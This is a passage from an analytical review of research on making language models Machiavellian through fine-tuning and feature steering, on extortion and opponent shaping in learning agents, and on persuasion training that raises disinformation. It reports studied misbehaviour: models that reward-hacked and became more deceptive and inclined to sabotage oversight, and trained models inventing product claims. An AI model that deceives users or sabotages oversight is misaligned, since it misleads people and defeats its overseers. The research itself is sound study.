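The models also faced 20 moral dilemmas. In half of them, causing harm would serve a greater good, so a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, might accept it. In the other half, both a utilitarian and someone who follows moral rules would reject the harm. The original models endorsed harm in 22.3 per cent of these latter cases, compared with 44.3 per cent for models trained on all three traits and 54.0 per cent for the Machiavellian ones. Where harm served a greater good, training on all three traits raised endorsement from 49.6 to 71.9 per cent. Both increases from training on all three traits were about 22 percentage points, so these models seem to have become readier to approve of harm whatever the reason for it. This does not fit well with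 the idea of a Machiavellian who weighs costs and benefits.

Lying changed less. In three of the test's choices, a model could gain by giving another player false information. The original models told an average of 1.03 lies out of 3, and models with all three traits told 1.44. Models with narcissistic training told the most, averaging 1.62.

These are substantial changes for such small training sets, but the training targeted the traits more directly than it might seem. The Machiavellian items train the model to strongly agree that it would cheat if it were unlikely to get caught, and to strongly disagree that there is never an excuse for lying. A model that gives darker answers after this has generalised much less than one that recommends bank robbery after being trained on car maintenance.

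Lulla and colleagues also gave the models an instruction that described them as trained to simulate personality profiles and told them to emulate the behaviour that goes with the traits. They added it to discourage the models from copying their training answers too closely. But the experiment was meant to detect that same behaviour, so it is hard to know how much the questionnaire items contributed on their own. The fine-tuned models were also of limited use for other tasks, because they had overfitted to the short answers in their training data. The tests collected only ratings and choices, so they do not settle the dispute over whether a model's questionnaire answers reflect a trait.

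Still, the result bears on a question that Vetter and colleagues could not answer, which is whether their successful training pairs worked because of the question-and-answer format or because a machine had written them. Psychologists wrote the items that Lulla and colleagues used, and the answers followed a fixed template. This suggests that the format may matter more than machine-written prose. However, the two groups measured different outcomes, and only Lulla and colleagues told their models to emulate a trait.

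### How closely the models resemble people

Lulla and colleagues say that the dark models closely mirrored antisocial people. For the comparison, they recruited 318 adults online and gave them the SD3, the ACME and a set of tasks that included the dilemmas, the lying test and several games of risk. Only 277 people had complete data, because of technical problems. The researchers predicted each person's trait scores from all the other measures, using a method that discards weak predictors.

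The predictions worked well for psychopathy, explaining about 54 per cent of the variance among people whose data had not been used to develop them, and moderately for Machiavellianism, at 26 per cent. For narcissism the figure was −9 per cent, which means that guessing the average for everyone would have been more accurate. This undermines the paper's finding that lying was most characteristic of narcissism in both people and models. The parallel for Machiavellianism is better, since people who scored high on it and models trained to be Machiavellian were both more willing to endorse harm for a greater good. However, the models also lied more after Machiavellian training, whereas lying did not help to predict Machiavellianism in people.

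The paper's abstract presents affective dissonance, which includes taking pleasure in other people's suffering, as the central empathy deficit connecting the three traits. An earlier study had found this by treating each scale as a point in a network and adding up the strength of its links to the others. When Lulla and colleagues repeated that analysis, affective resonance, or caring about what others feel, came first with a score of 1.21, followed by psychopathy (1.07) and affective dissonance (1.00), so the replication did not quite succeed. The predictions do give the emphasis on dissonance some support, since it was the only empathy measure that reliably went with all three traits. A network score also counts a scale's links to the other empathy scales, so it is a rather indirect measure of what connects the dark traits.

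### Steering Llama towards the Dark Triad

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B instead of fine-tuning it. They gave the model 140 questionnaire items and had it explain its view of each one twice, first as a manipulative and entitled person and then as a kind and ethical one. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for the features that differed most between the two sets of answers, and chose three, labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

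For comparison, they picked three other features by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian". Turning these up changed how the model described itself, raising its SD3 score from 2.56 to 2.96, but left its choices in everyday scenarios almost unchanged. This is a good reason to distrust feature labels, including the label "Machiavellian Strategist" in Qwen.

The three features from the first method raised scores on both measures. The SD3 score rose to 3.31. On a new set of 12 scenarios, with answers from 1 (the mildest) to 5 (the darkest), the average rose from 1.38 to 1.60 with weak steering and to 2.15 with stronger steering. The steered model was much more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage and to claim credit for a team's work. Both answers moved from 2 to 4.

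The model's empathy scores changed roughly as one would expect of a manipulator. Callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while cognitive empathy, here the self-reported ability to read people, fell only from 3.92 to 3.50.

Berg and Lulla also argue that the three features reinforce each other, because their combined effect on the scenarios was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Their figures don't support this. Separately, the features raised the average by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, a total of 0.85, but together they raised it by only 0.77. A few individual answers did change much more when all three features were active.

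The results on the dilemmas are harder to interpret. Steering towards the dark features raised endorsement of harm from 20 per cent to about 50 per cent, whether or not the harm served a greater good. But steering away from them also raised it, to 40 per cent where the harm served no greater good and 36 per cent where it did. If the dilemmas measured a dark trait, steering away from the features should have lowered endorsement or left it unchanged. Perhaps almost any strong interference with the model makes it answer these questions worse.

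### Why an effect size of 10.62 is less than it seems

The paper's most striking number is the effect of steering on the scenarios, d = 10.62. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within each group:

d = (2.15 − 1.38) / spread

Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. The value here is above 10 because the spread is only about 0.07. The averages differ by only 0.77 points on a five-point scale, and the steered model's average is still well below the midpoint of 3.

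In a study of people, the spread reflects how much individuals differ, but here it comes from asking one model the same 12 questions five times, with settings that allowed little variation. If the five runs had varied by half a point, the same change would have given a d of about 1.5. If they had been identical, d would have been infinite. In another condition, Berg and Lulla told the model to be deeply Machiavellian, and d was 107.

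So the figure shows that the change was repeatable in this model with these questions, but it is little evidence of how large the change was or whether another model would show it. The change was also uneven across scenarios, which the average does not show. By the reported figures, four of the 12 scenarios account for about three quarters of the change: the colleague's mistake, the stolen credit, a profitable misunderstanding and retaliation for an insult.

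### Did the dark models lie more?

The two papers' results on deception seem to conflict. Fine-tuning raised the number of lies from 1.03 to 1.44 out of 3, but steering made no difference. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has protected honesty more thoroughly than other virtues, so a model can become exploitative without becoming deceptive.

Most of their evidence comes from a game much like the one in the earlier paper, in which the model sends a message to a player who trusts it. Llama's answers were the same in every condition, even when it was told to manipulate others for personal gain. If the game can't detect dishonesty in a model given that instruction, it probably can't detect it in a steered one. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two options as a check, the model still recommended the same option, which suggests that its answer depended little on who would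 gain.

Two of the 12 scenarios, one about letting a colleague take the blame and the other about hiding a defect from a car buyer, provide better evidence. The steered model gave the mildest possible answer to both, as it had before steering. These questions could detect a change, because the model with the Machiavellian instruction averaged 4.83 across all 12, so it must have given each at least a 3. There is therefore some sign, based on only two questions, that exploitation and deception can change separately in Llama.

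It is too early to conclude that safety training protects honesty in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that training GPT-4o on insecure code increased deception more than any other behavior measured. The two Dark Triad studies may not conflict, because the rise in lying after fine-tuning is an average over seven models, only one of which was Llama.

The fine-tuning and steering studies also appear to conflict on affective dissonance, because they score it in opposite directions. In the fine-tuning study, as in the original questionnaire, a higher score means more empathy, and Machiavellian training lowered the score from 4.64 to 2.39. In the steering study, a higher score means more enjoyment of other people's suffering, and steering raised it from 1.25 to 2.33. Subtracting the steering scores from 6 puts them on the fine-tuning study's scale, where they fall from 4.75 to 3.67.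 Both methods therefore made the model's answers more sadistic, and Machiavellian fine-tuning had about twice the effect.

### Producing a disposition and finding one

Together, these studies are strong evidence that researchers can make a language model callous and exploitative with very little effort. Anyone able to fine-tune a model could therefore build a manipulative agent on purpose, and researchers can use the same methods to put manipulative personas into groups of agents. A model could also become this way by accident. Wang and colleagues found that a model became mildly misaligned when only a quarter of its health training data was subtly wrong, and a company could plausibly make that mistake without noticing.

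None of this shows that the models people use every day have such a disposition when nobody has pushed them towards it. In both Dark Triad studies, the researchers chose the traits and then pushed the models towards them. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on good medical, legal or security advice, no more than 0.4 per cent of the answers were misaligned. An actor can play a convincing swindler without being one, and a model's ability to represent a swindler is similarly weak evidence about how it will behave at work.

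Wang and colleagues also studied models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks because cheating could earn a reward. This is the closest result to an unprompted case, since nobody had shown the models villainous answers or asked them to adopt a persona. The models scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but they became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona feature became more active.

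## The view that competition and training can select for exploitative AI agents

An AI agent could also become exploitative without copying a human character. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so if cheating a customer or another agent earns more reward than dealing fairly, training will favour cheating. Competition can have the same effect without anyone designing a reward, if developers keep the agents that win and drop the rest. Similarly, the sales manager's firm didn't need to teach anyone to backdate contracts, because promoting whoever had the best quarterly figures was enough to encourage it.

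This view is hard to test with language models, because any cheating they learn may draw on characters in their pre-training text. Game theory and small programs that have never processed human writing provide cleaner evidence.

### An extortion strategy worked through

In the usual version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. When the same two players meet many times, each can reward or punish the other. Researchers had generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an opponent to accept an unfair share, but Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that some simple strategies can.

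Both players can be sure of at least 1 point a round by always defecting, so anything above 1 is a surplus. An extortion strategy fixes the ratio between the two surpluses:

extortioner's average − 1 = extortion factor × (victim's average − 1)

With an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner gets three points of surplus for every one the victim gets. The extortioner's strategy depends only on the last round. The table shows the extortioner's chance of cooperating after each outcome, and the surpluses from that outcome.

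| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Extortioner's surplus | Victim's surplus | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These odd fractions come from the last column. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the extortioner's probability of cooperating falls from 1 to 11/13 after both players cooperate, a drop of 4/26. It falls by 13/26 if only the extortioner cooperated, and rises by 7/26 if only the victim did. Each change is the number in the last column divided by 26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling forever. The last column must then average zero too, so the extortioner's surplus is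 three times the victim's, whatever the victim does. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a general proof along these lines.

Suppose the victim always cooperates. After cooperating, the extortioner defects with probability 2/13, and after defecting it cooperates with probability 7/26. In the long run it must switch equally often in both directions, so if c is the share of rounds in which it cooperates:

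c × 2/13 = (1 − c) × 7/26

This gives c = 7/11, and the average scores follow:

extortioner = 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 41/11, or about 3.73

victim = 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 0 = 21/11, or about 1.91

The same method works for other victims.

| Victim's play | Extortioner's average | Victim's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

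The victim does best by cooperating every round, even though it earns less than the 3 points a round it would get with a fair partner. Press and Dyson simulated a victim facing an extortion factor of 5 that adjusted its play in small steps to raise its own score. In all ten runs they plotted, the extortioner reached the highest score its strategy allows, but they did not prove that this always happens. A longer memory doesn't help the victim, because against an opponent who remembers only one round, any long-memory strategy scores the same as some short-memory one.

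Extortioners can't increase the factor without limit. As it grows, the victim's best score falls towards 1 and the victim has less reason to cooperate. A victim who understands that the extortioner might change strategy can also refuse to cooperate and hope for better terms. Refusing works only if the extortioner is paying attention. A junior who turns down a small share of the bonus may get a better offer from a manager who needs the signature, but not if a fixed company formula sets the share.

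It is unclear how well extortion works on people. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier experiment in which participants cooperated only half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, so generosity earned more. The paper itself concludes that extortion earns more, and suggests that the earlier participants may have had too little opportunity to learn.

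None of the four probabilities represents callousness or any understanding of the victim, so exploitation requires neither. But Press and Dyson found these strategies by algebra, which leaves open whether learning or selection would arrive at them.

### Why extortioners do badly against each other

When two extortioners meet, each tries to get a surplus three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. Once they have both defected in the same round, neither ever cooperates again, and each gets 1 point a round, while two cooperators would each get 3. Tit-for-tat also holds an extortioner to 1 point a round, because it keeps the two players' long-run scores equal.

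An extortioner's success therefore depends on how common extortioners are. With the payoffs above, extortioners and unconditional cooperators both average about 2.52 in a population where four players in nine are extortioners and the rest are unconditional cooperators. That mixture would not last if other strategies could enter, because a player who always defected would average 3.22 in it.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players copied successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. Extortioners were never the most common type. In reasonably large populations, they helped cooperation to spread. They could replace unconditional defectors by chance, and a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift could then replace the extortioners. This strategy cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. With the study's payoffs, selection stopped favouring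 extortion once the population had more than about ten members.

Extortion does better in very small populations because relative scores matter more there. A player with only one rival wins by outscoring that rival, even if both score poorly.

Extortion can also last when the two sides belong to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners on one side then never meet each other. The side that adapts more slowly has the advantage, because the faster side learns to cooperate with a partner that won't change. In one of the simulations, the slower side ended up with more than 90 per cent of the surplus. Something similar might happen if a company's negotiating agent stayed the same for a year while its suppliers' agents retrained every week, although nobody has shown this with real agents.

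### Learners that shape other learners

An ordinary learning program adjusts its play after each game as though its opponent will stay the same. Two such "naive" learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting against each other. In opponent shaping, a learner takes account of how its own moves change what the other learns. A manager does something similar by publicly thanking a junior employee for the first false date in order to influence what the junior does next quarter.

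Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, built a shaper by treating each complete game as a single move in a larger game. The opponent updated its strategy after every game, while the shaper was rewarded for its total over the whole series, so it could gain by giving something up early. The shaper did not need to know how the opponent learned.

In their version of the game, each player scored −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. Against a naive learner, the shaper averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14. The learner could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting, so this was worse for it than extortion in Press and Dyson's sense. The shaper played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between extortion-like play and plain defection. Each time the learner adjusted to one, the shaper had already switched to the other.

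The shaper could no longer stay one step ahead when its opponent could see its next strategy and work out the best reply. It settled instead on a strategy very close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged −0.71. Lu and colleagues believed theirs was the first learning algorithm to discover this strategy. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) later reported extortion-like play in longer games and in a game with coins on a grid, and *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that Press and Dyson's formula closely fitted the strategies its agents had learned.

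These experiments showed, as the algebra had not, that programs can learn from payoffs to exploit others, without human text to imitate or instructions to exploit anyone. However, the designer chose to reward the programs for influencing a learner, and the victim never detected the exploitation.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the idea to language models. Two copies of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, played by writing a single letter for each move. When both were naive learners, they ended up defecting and each got 1 point a round. The researchers then turned one copy into a shaper. They showed it a running count of past outcomes and updated it only once every five games, while its opponent was updated after every game. The shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and the opponent 0.10.

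During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, then reduced it again until it gave almost nothing back. It also exploited opponents that were initially less cooperative, though it took longer to reduce its own cooperation against them. Giving a naive learner a summary of past moves did not produce the same effect.

The result depended on the payoffs. In a stag hunt, where two hunters do best by cooperating but each can play safe alone, the shaper led both players to cooperate and raised each player's average payoff from 1.30 to 3.96. When the researchers changed the shaper's reward in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation earned it the most, both players learned to cooperate. The exploitation therefore looks much more like a strategy than a trait, since the same training method produced an exploiter or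 a good partner depending on the rewards.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested one small model in games with two possible moves and no conversation. The opponent also kept training on its games with the shaper. This kind of influence would not work on an agent whose weights stay fixed, so the risk mainly concerns agents that keep learning from their interactions with others.

### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

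Researchers had already looked for a conflict between reward and ethics in richer settings. The 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark had agents play text adventure games and recorded both the points they earned and the harm they did. The results showed some tension between earning points and avoiding harm, but people had written the stories and decided what earned points, so the benchmark could not separate the effect of reward from that of human fiction.

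El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used tasks closer to commercial ones. They trained two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini played 20 customers, voters or readers who chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

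The audience judged messages only by how appealing they were. The models had instructions to stay truthful, and nobody rewarded them for lying, but one trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article gave the toll as at least 78.

El and Zou measured such problems by having GPT-4o compare each message with its source. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version, in percentage points above 50.

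| Task and model | Gain | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
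| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's most quoted figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or about three more false posts in every hundred. The change is real, and the three measurements behind each figure agreed closely. In the same task, however, Llama became more popular while its disinformation fell by more than a quarter. El and Zou measured five problems in both models, including disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, and count increases in nine of the ten cases.

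The sales results are weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. The 14.0 per cent rise is Llama's increase from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, about three more misleading pitches per thousand, and repeated measurements of the untrained model differed by more than that. The abstract's election figures also combine one model's gain in votes with the other's rise in disinformation. Qwen's sales results fit poorly with the idea that models gain sales by becoming less honest, since the simpler training method raised its misrepresentation by more than half but hardly changed its sales.

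El and Zou checked whether their results depended on the simulated audience by replacing its biographies with demographic profiles. The trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose, by 18.0 and 19.3 per cent on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. They also asked real people to choose between product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, and people preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases. This shows that the sales gains carry over to humans, but not that people were responding to the false claims.

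This is moderate evidence that training for popularity can make a model somewhat less honest, and that the effect varies a great deal between models and tasks. It isn't evidence of a Machiavellian disposition, because El and Zou examined only the kinds of message they had trained the models to write. The incentive resembles the sales manager's bonus scheme, which paid for signed contracts without anyone checking the dates. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the system rejected the election task, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

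### Could competition favour spite?

A spiteful agent would harm others even when this leaves it worse off, like the students who did tedious work for the chance to blast an opponent with noise. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. Spite includes vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group. They argue that training could produce spite in several ways.

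The simplest way to select for exploitative agents is to reward them for beating others. Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one can spend 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's, leaving itself with 9 and its rival with 7. Rewarding each agent for its own points discourages this, but keeping only the higher scorer encourages it. The same reasoning explains why extortion does better in very small populations, since hurting one of a thousand competitors barely changes anyone's rank.

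Spite can also make threats believable. If others expect an agent to fight even when fighting would harm it, they may give way. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) models this for states and finds that "irrationally" tough actors get better bargains but also end up in more wasteful conflicts. Lu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a game of Chicken in which each driver lost 100 points in a crash. An older shaping algorithm called LOLA tended to drive straight at its opponent. It averaged 0.94 points out of a possible 1 against a naive learner, which learned to swerve, but −85.96 against another copy of itself.

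Third, agents might learn spite from people, if the humans they imitate often retaliate when it does them no good. Finally, a useful habit may generalise badly. For example, agents might learn to cooperate because each threatens to punish any defection for ever. If the threat works, no agent defects or has to punish another, so training never penalises the punishment for being too harsh. The agents might then apply it in full after a trivial offence in a new setting.

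Macé and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for their absolute scores, giving them some credit for benefiting others, and removing vengeful examples from the data they imitate. These measures seem to take little effort, but developers will want agents to punish some uncooperative behaviour, and it is hard to tell justified punishment from spite. A less spiteful agent might also get worse offers from aggressive ones, although Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

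Their argument is theoretical, and they acknowledge its weak points. They are not confident that developers could reduce spite in a badly aligned system, because nobody knows how the habits an agent forms early in training relate to its eventual goals. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, selection in evolutionary models can favour a preference for helping others as well as one for harming them, and many of these models restrict the strategies that agents can use.

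### When repeated play favours cooperation

The main argument against expecting exploitation is that cooperators often win when players meet repeatedly and remember what happened. Tit-for-tat won twice in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reviews. Axelrod found that successful strategies never defected first, retaliated against defection, and forgave. But tit-for-tat copes badly with errors, as it did in the simulations based on students' play, because one mistaken defection can set off a long exchange of retaliation.

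In a later and much larger study, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them. Whether exploiters beat cooperators therefore depends on the opponents and the rules, and anyone who predicts that competition will corrupt AI agents needs to specify both.

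Learning can also produce cooperation. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* describes a strategy that a learning program found without copying a human design. The strategy bases its moves on the previous two rounds and uses a form of reciprocity. It beat a wide range of opponents and, when the researchers added it to a mixed population, it spread and raised the level of cooperation. Lu and colleagues' shaper, which exploited every other algorithm they tried in the prisoner's dilemma, averaged −1.01 against copies of itself, almost the score for full cooperation. To get this result, they had to start its training against naive learners and gradually replace them with copies.

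El and Zou cite several studies of cultural evolution, in which successive groups of language models pass on what they have learned, and say that repeated interaction in such studies can lead to cooperation and social norms. Their own experiment had no repeated interaction. The simulated customers chose between two pitches and never received the product, so a false claim about silicone could not lead to a return, a bad review or a lost customer. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented facts. A fairer test of competition would let customers come back, and the deception they measured might not persist under those conditions.

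Reputation does little about lies that customers never discover, though, and it can fail when a seller can easily change its name. Cooperation can also be selective. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) studied 164 strategies in evolving populations and trained some new ones to do well there. The strategies that best resisted invasion used a "handshake", a sequence of opening moves by which copies recognise each other. Hilbe and colleagues mention related strategies that extort only opponents that lack the right tag. This could matter for AI agents, because a company may run thousands of copies of one model. Agents that had learned such a handshake would look cooperative in any test that paired them only with one another.

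## The objection that a model plays a part and has no trait

Competition and training on human text might each make an AI agent exploitative, but sceptics doubt that this would be a personality trait. An actor can convincingly play a manipulative sales manager without ever cheating a colleague, and language models can play thousands of such parts. A model's high score on Machiavellianism may show only that the prompt led it to play a Machiavellian character.

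A trait is stable across situations, so it should help predict what someone will do next. Questionnaires work, as far as they do, because people's answers correlate with their behavior. A model has learned from much writing about personality, probably including the questionnaires, so it could answer as a Machiavellian would without behaving like one.

Psychopathy is also hard to apply to models because most definitions include a lack of feelings such as remorse. If language models feel nothing, they all meet that part of the definition, including those that refuse to help with fraud. If they do feel something, nobody knows how to measure it, and a model's statement that it feels no remorse doesn't show whether it does. Either way, a lack of feelings can't be used to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Machiavellianism is easier to apply because people can observe manipulation.

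### Faking good and faking bad

Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, gave seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, reasons to hide their faults, as job applicants do, or to exaggerate them, as defendants sometimes do. They used a test called TRAIT, which has about 1,000 everyday scenarios for each Dark Triad trait. Each scenario offers four responses, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it. The score is the percentage of high-trait responses chosen.

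In the baseline condition, the researchers told the models that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In the "fake good" conditions, the test was part of an application to work at a psychological treatment centre, or part of a court's review of whether a prisoner was ready for looser custody. In the "fake bad" conditions, it was for a senior manager who would have to make decisions that hurt employees, or for a defendant who might get treatment instead of harsh punishment. The instructions described each situation but did not tell the models how to answer.

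Most models gave less Machiavellian and narcissistic answers when applying to the treatment centre, and darker ones when applying for the management job. The court settings had smaller and less consistent effects. Most models' psychopathy scores started close to zero, so they had little room to fall. Under the "fake bad" instructions, some psychopathy scores rose and others fell.

The changes were much larger when Popa and colleagues told the models what impression to give. When asked to project "a ruthless strategic profile" for the management job, most models scored more than 70 percentage points higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism. Psychopathy scores also rose a lot in several models. In the court setting, where the models were told to simulate severe psychological deficits, scores rose less but still substantially. In some of these conditions, GPT-4.1 gave no usable answer to between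 37 and 61 per cent of the questions, possibly because of its safety mechanisms.

A rise of 70 points is less surprising than it sounds, because "ruthless" and "strategic" almost define Machiavellianism, and a model that follows instructions should choose the ruthless option. The effect may have been smaller in court because a defendant who wants to seem impaired has less reason to seem manipulative. The first experiment is better evidence for the sceptics, because the models adjusted to a description of the situation alone. However, the researchers used only one wording for each situation, so they can't separate the effect of the situation from the effect of the wording.

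People also fake their answers, and a score that changes with the audience does not prove that a person lacks the trait. But a person who is promised privacy has a reason to stop pretending. For a model, that promise is another description of a situation, so researchers have no particular reason to treat the baseline as its honest answer.

### The Short Dark Triad with 17 personas

Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck (2026), in *Lighting the Dark Side of the Model*, gave the SD3 to 12 models and assigned them 17 personas. One persona was neutral, described only as "human", and the other 16 specified an age, a gender or a religious background. The researchers asked each question 100 times per persona and collected more than 540,000 answers. The table compares some of the average scores with those of 998 people from the scale's original samples.

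| Who answered | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.20 | 2.83 | 2.16 |
| Models as a "human" | 2.81 | 3.13 | 2.26 |
| Models as a man | 2.89 | 3.15 | 2.42 |
| Models as a 54-year-old senior expert | 2.71 | 3.44 | 1.95 |
| Models as a 72-year-old pensioner | 2.56 | 2.80 | 1.70 |
| Models as a religious Sikh | 1.70 | 2.77 | 1.60 |

All six religious personas lowered all three scores, while an atheist persona barely changed them. Replacing the "human" persona with a Sikh believer cut the Machiavellianism score by 1.1 points, which is almost twice the standard deviation among people. Kratzke and colleagues report smaller effect sizes because they divide by the spread across individual questions and models, which is much wider than the spread of people's average scores.

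The answers were fairly consistent within a persona. When a question was repeated, the models gave their most common answer between 57 and 93 per cent of the time on average, depending on the model. An actor with a script would also be consistent, so this consistency doesn't help to tell a trait from a role. Kratzke and colleagues conclude that the personas bring out social norms in the training text, such as the expectation that religious people are modest and kind, and that the scores describe responses to a prompt rather than traits. Their data support this well. Even for the neutral scores, the models were playing a part, because they were answering as a human.

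The choice of test also seems to matter. The models in this study scored highest on narcissism, while those that Popa and colleagues tested scored highest on Machiavellianism, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and scoring methods. A more basic problem is that models often agree with statements that contradict each other, according to research reviewed in *ActTraitBench* (2026).

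### Does stated personality predict what a model does?

A changeable score could still be useful if the model's conduct changed with it. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested this by giving 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-control. The models then did several tasks from psychology, such as choosing how many cards to turn over in a gambling game or deciding whether to change a moral judgment after a user disagreed. About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Only 52 per cent of those went in the direction researchers expect in people, when chance alone would give 50 per cent.

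Telling the models to be agreeable made them rate themselves far more agreeable but had little or inconsistent effect on how often they gave in to the user. On this evidence, an agent that describes itself as considerate may be no more considerate than one that doesn't.

This was a hard test, though, because even in people a broad trait rarely correlates with a single behaviour at more than .20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 11 models, therefore added questions about the exact behaviour to be measured, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47.

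The Big Five scores again did not predict the models' behaviour. The specific questions predicted it much better when the models answered them in the same conversation as the task, with an average correlation of .40 for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. Honesty here concerned how well a model judged its own confidence, and sycophancy means giving in to the user's opinion. The researchers then put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The last column of the table shows how closely a model's behaviour matched between the two arrangements.

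| Behaviour | Stated attitude or intention and behaviour, same conversation | The same link, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

For sycophancy, the questions seem to have caused the behaviour they predicted. A model that had just answered questions about agreeing with others tended to act on what it had read, and it behaved differently when the questions were not in the conversation. For implicit bias, the models' tendency to pair social groups with stereotypes was almost perfectly stable, as a trait should be, but models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more biased answers. So a model can have a stable disposition and describe it wrongly.

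Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link across separate conversations. Berg and Lulla steered Llama 3.3 70B towards the Dark Triad, so the questionnaire answers in their study may be more trustworthy than most. But some features in that study raised the model's SD3 score and barely changed its choices. Qwen 235B, the only model to do clearly better than chance in the 2025 study, fell from .72 to −.14 when Kocielnik and colleagues separated the conversations. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-descriptions more consistent but did not restore the link in any of the nine models that lacked it.

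Questionnaires written for humans may also cover the wrong things. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about known habits of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. He asked each of 25 models every question 30 times. He also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests from the same models. Three language models rated all 2,500, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

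The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at an average of only .09. The human and machine ratings correlated with each other at .51, so there were real differences between the models for a questionnaire to detect. People judged caution most reliably, yet its correlation with self-description was −.14. The highest correlation was .40, for verbosity, which could have been chance with only 25 models. Contreras also found that direct questions and short scenarios about the same habits produced unrelated rankings of the models.

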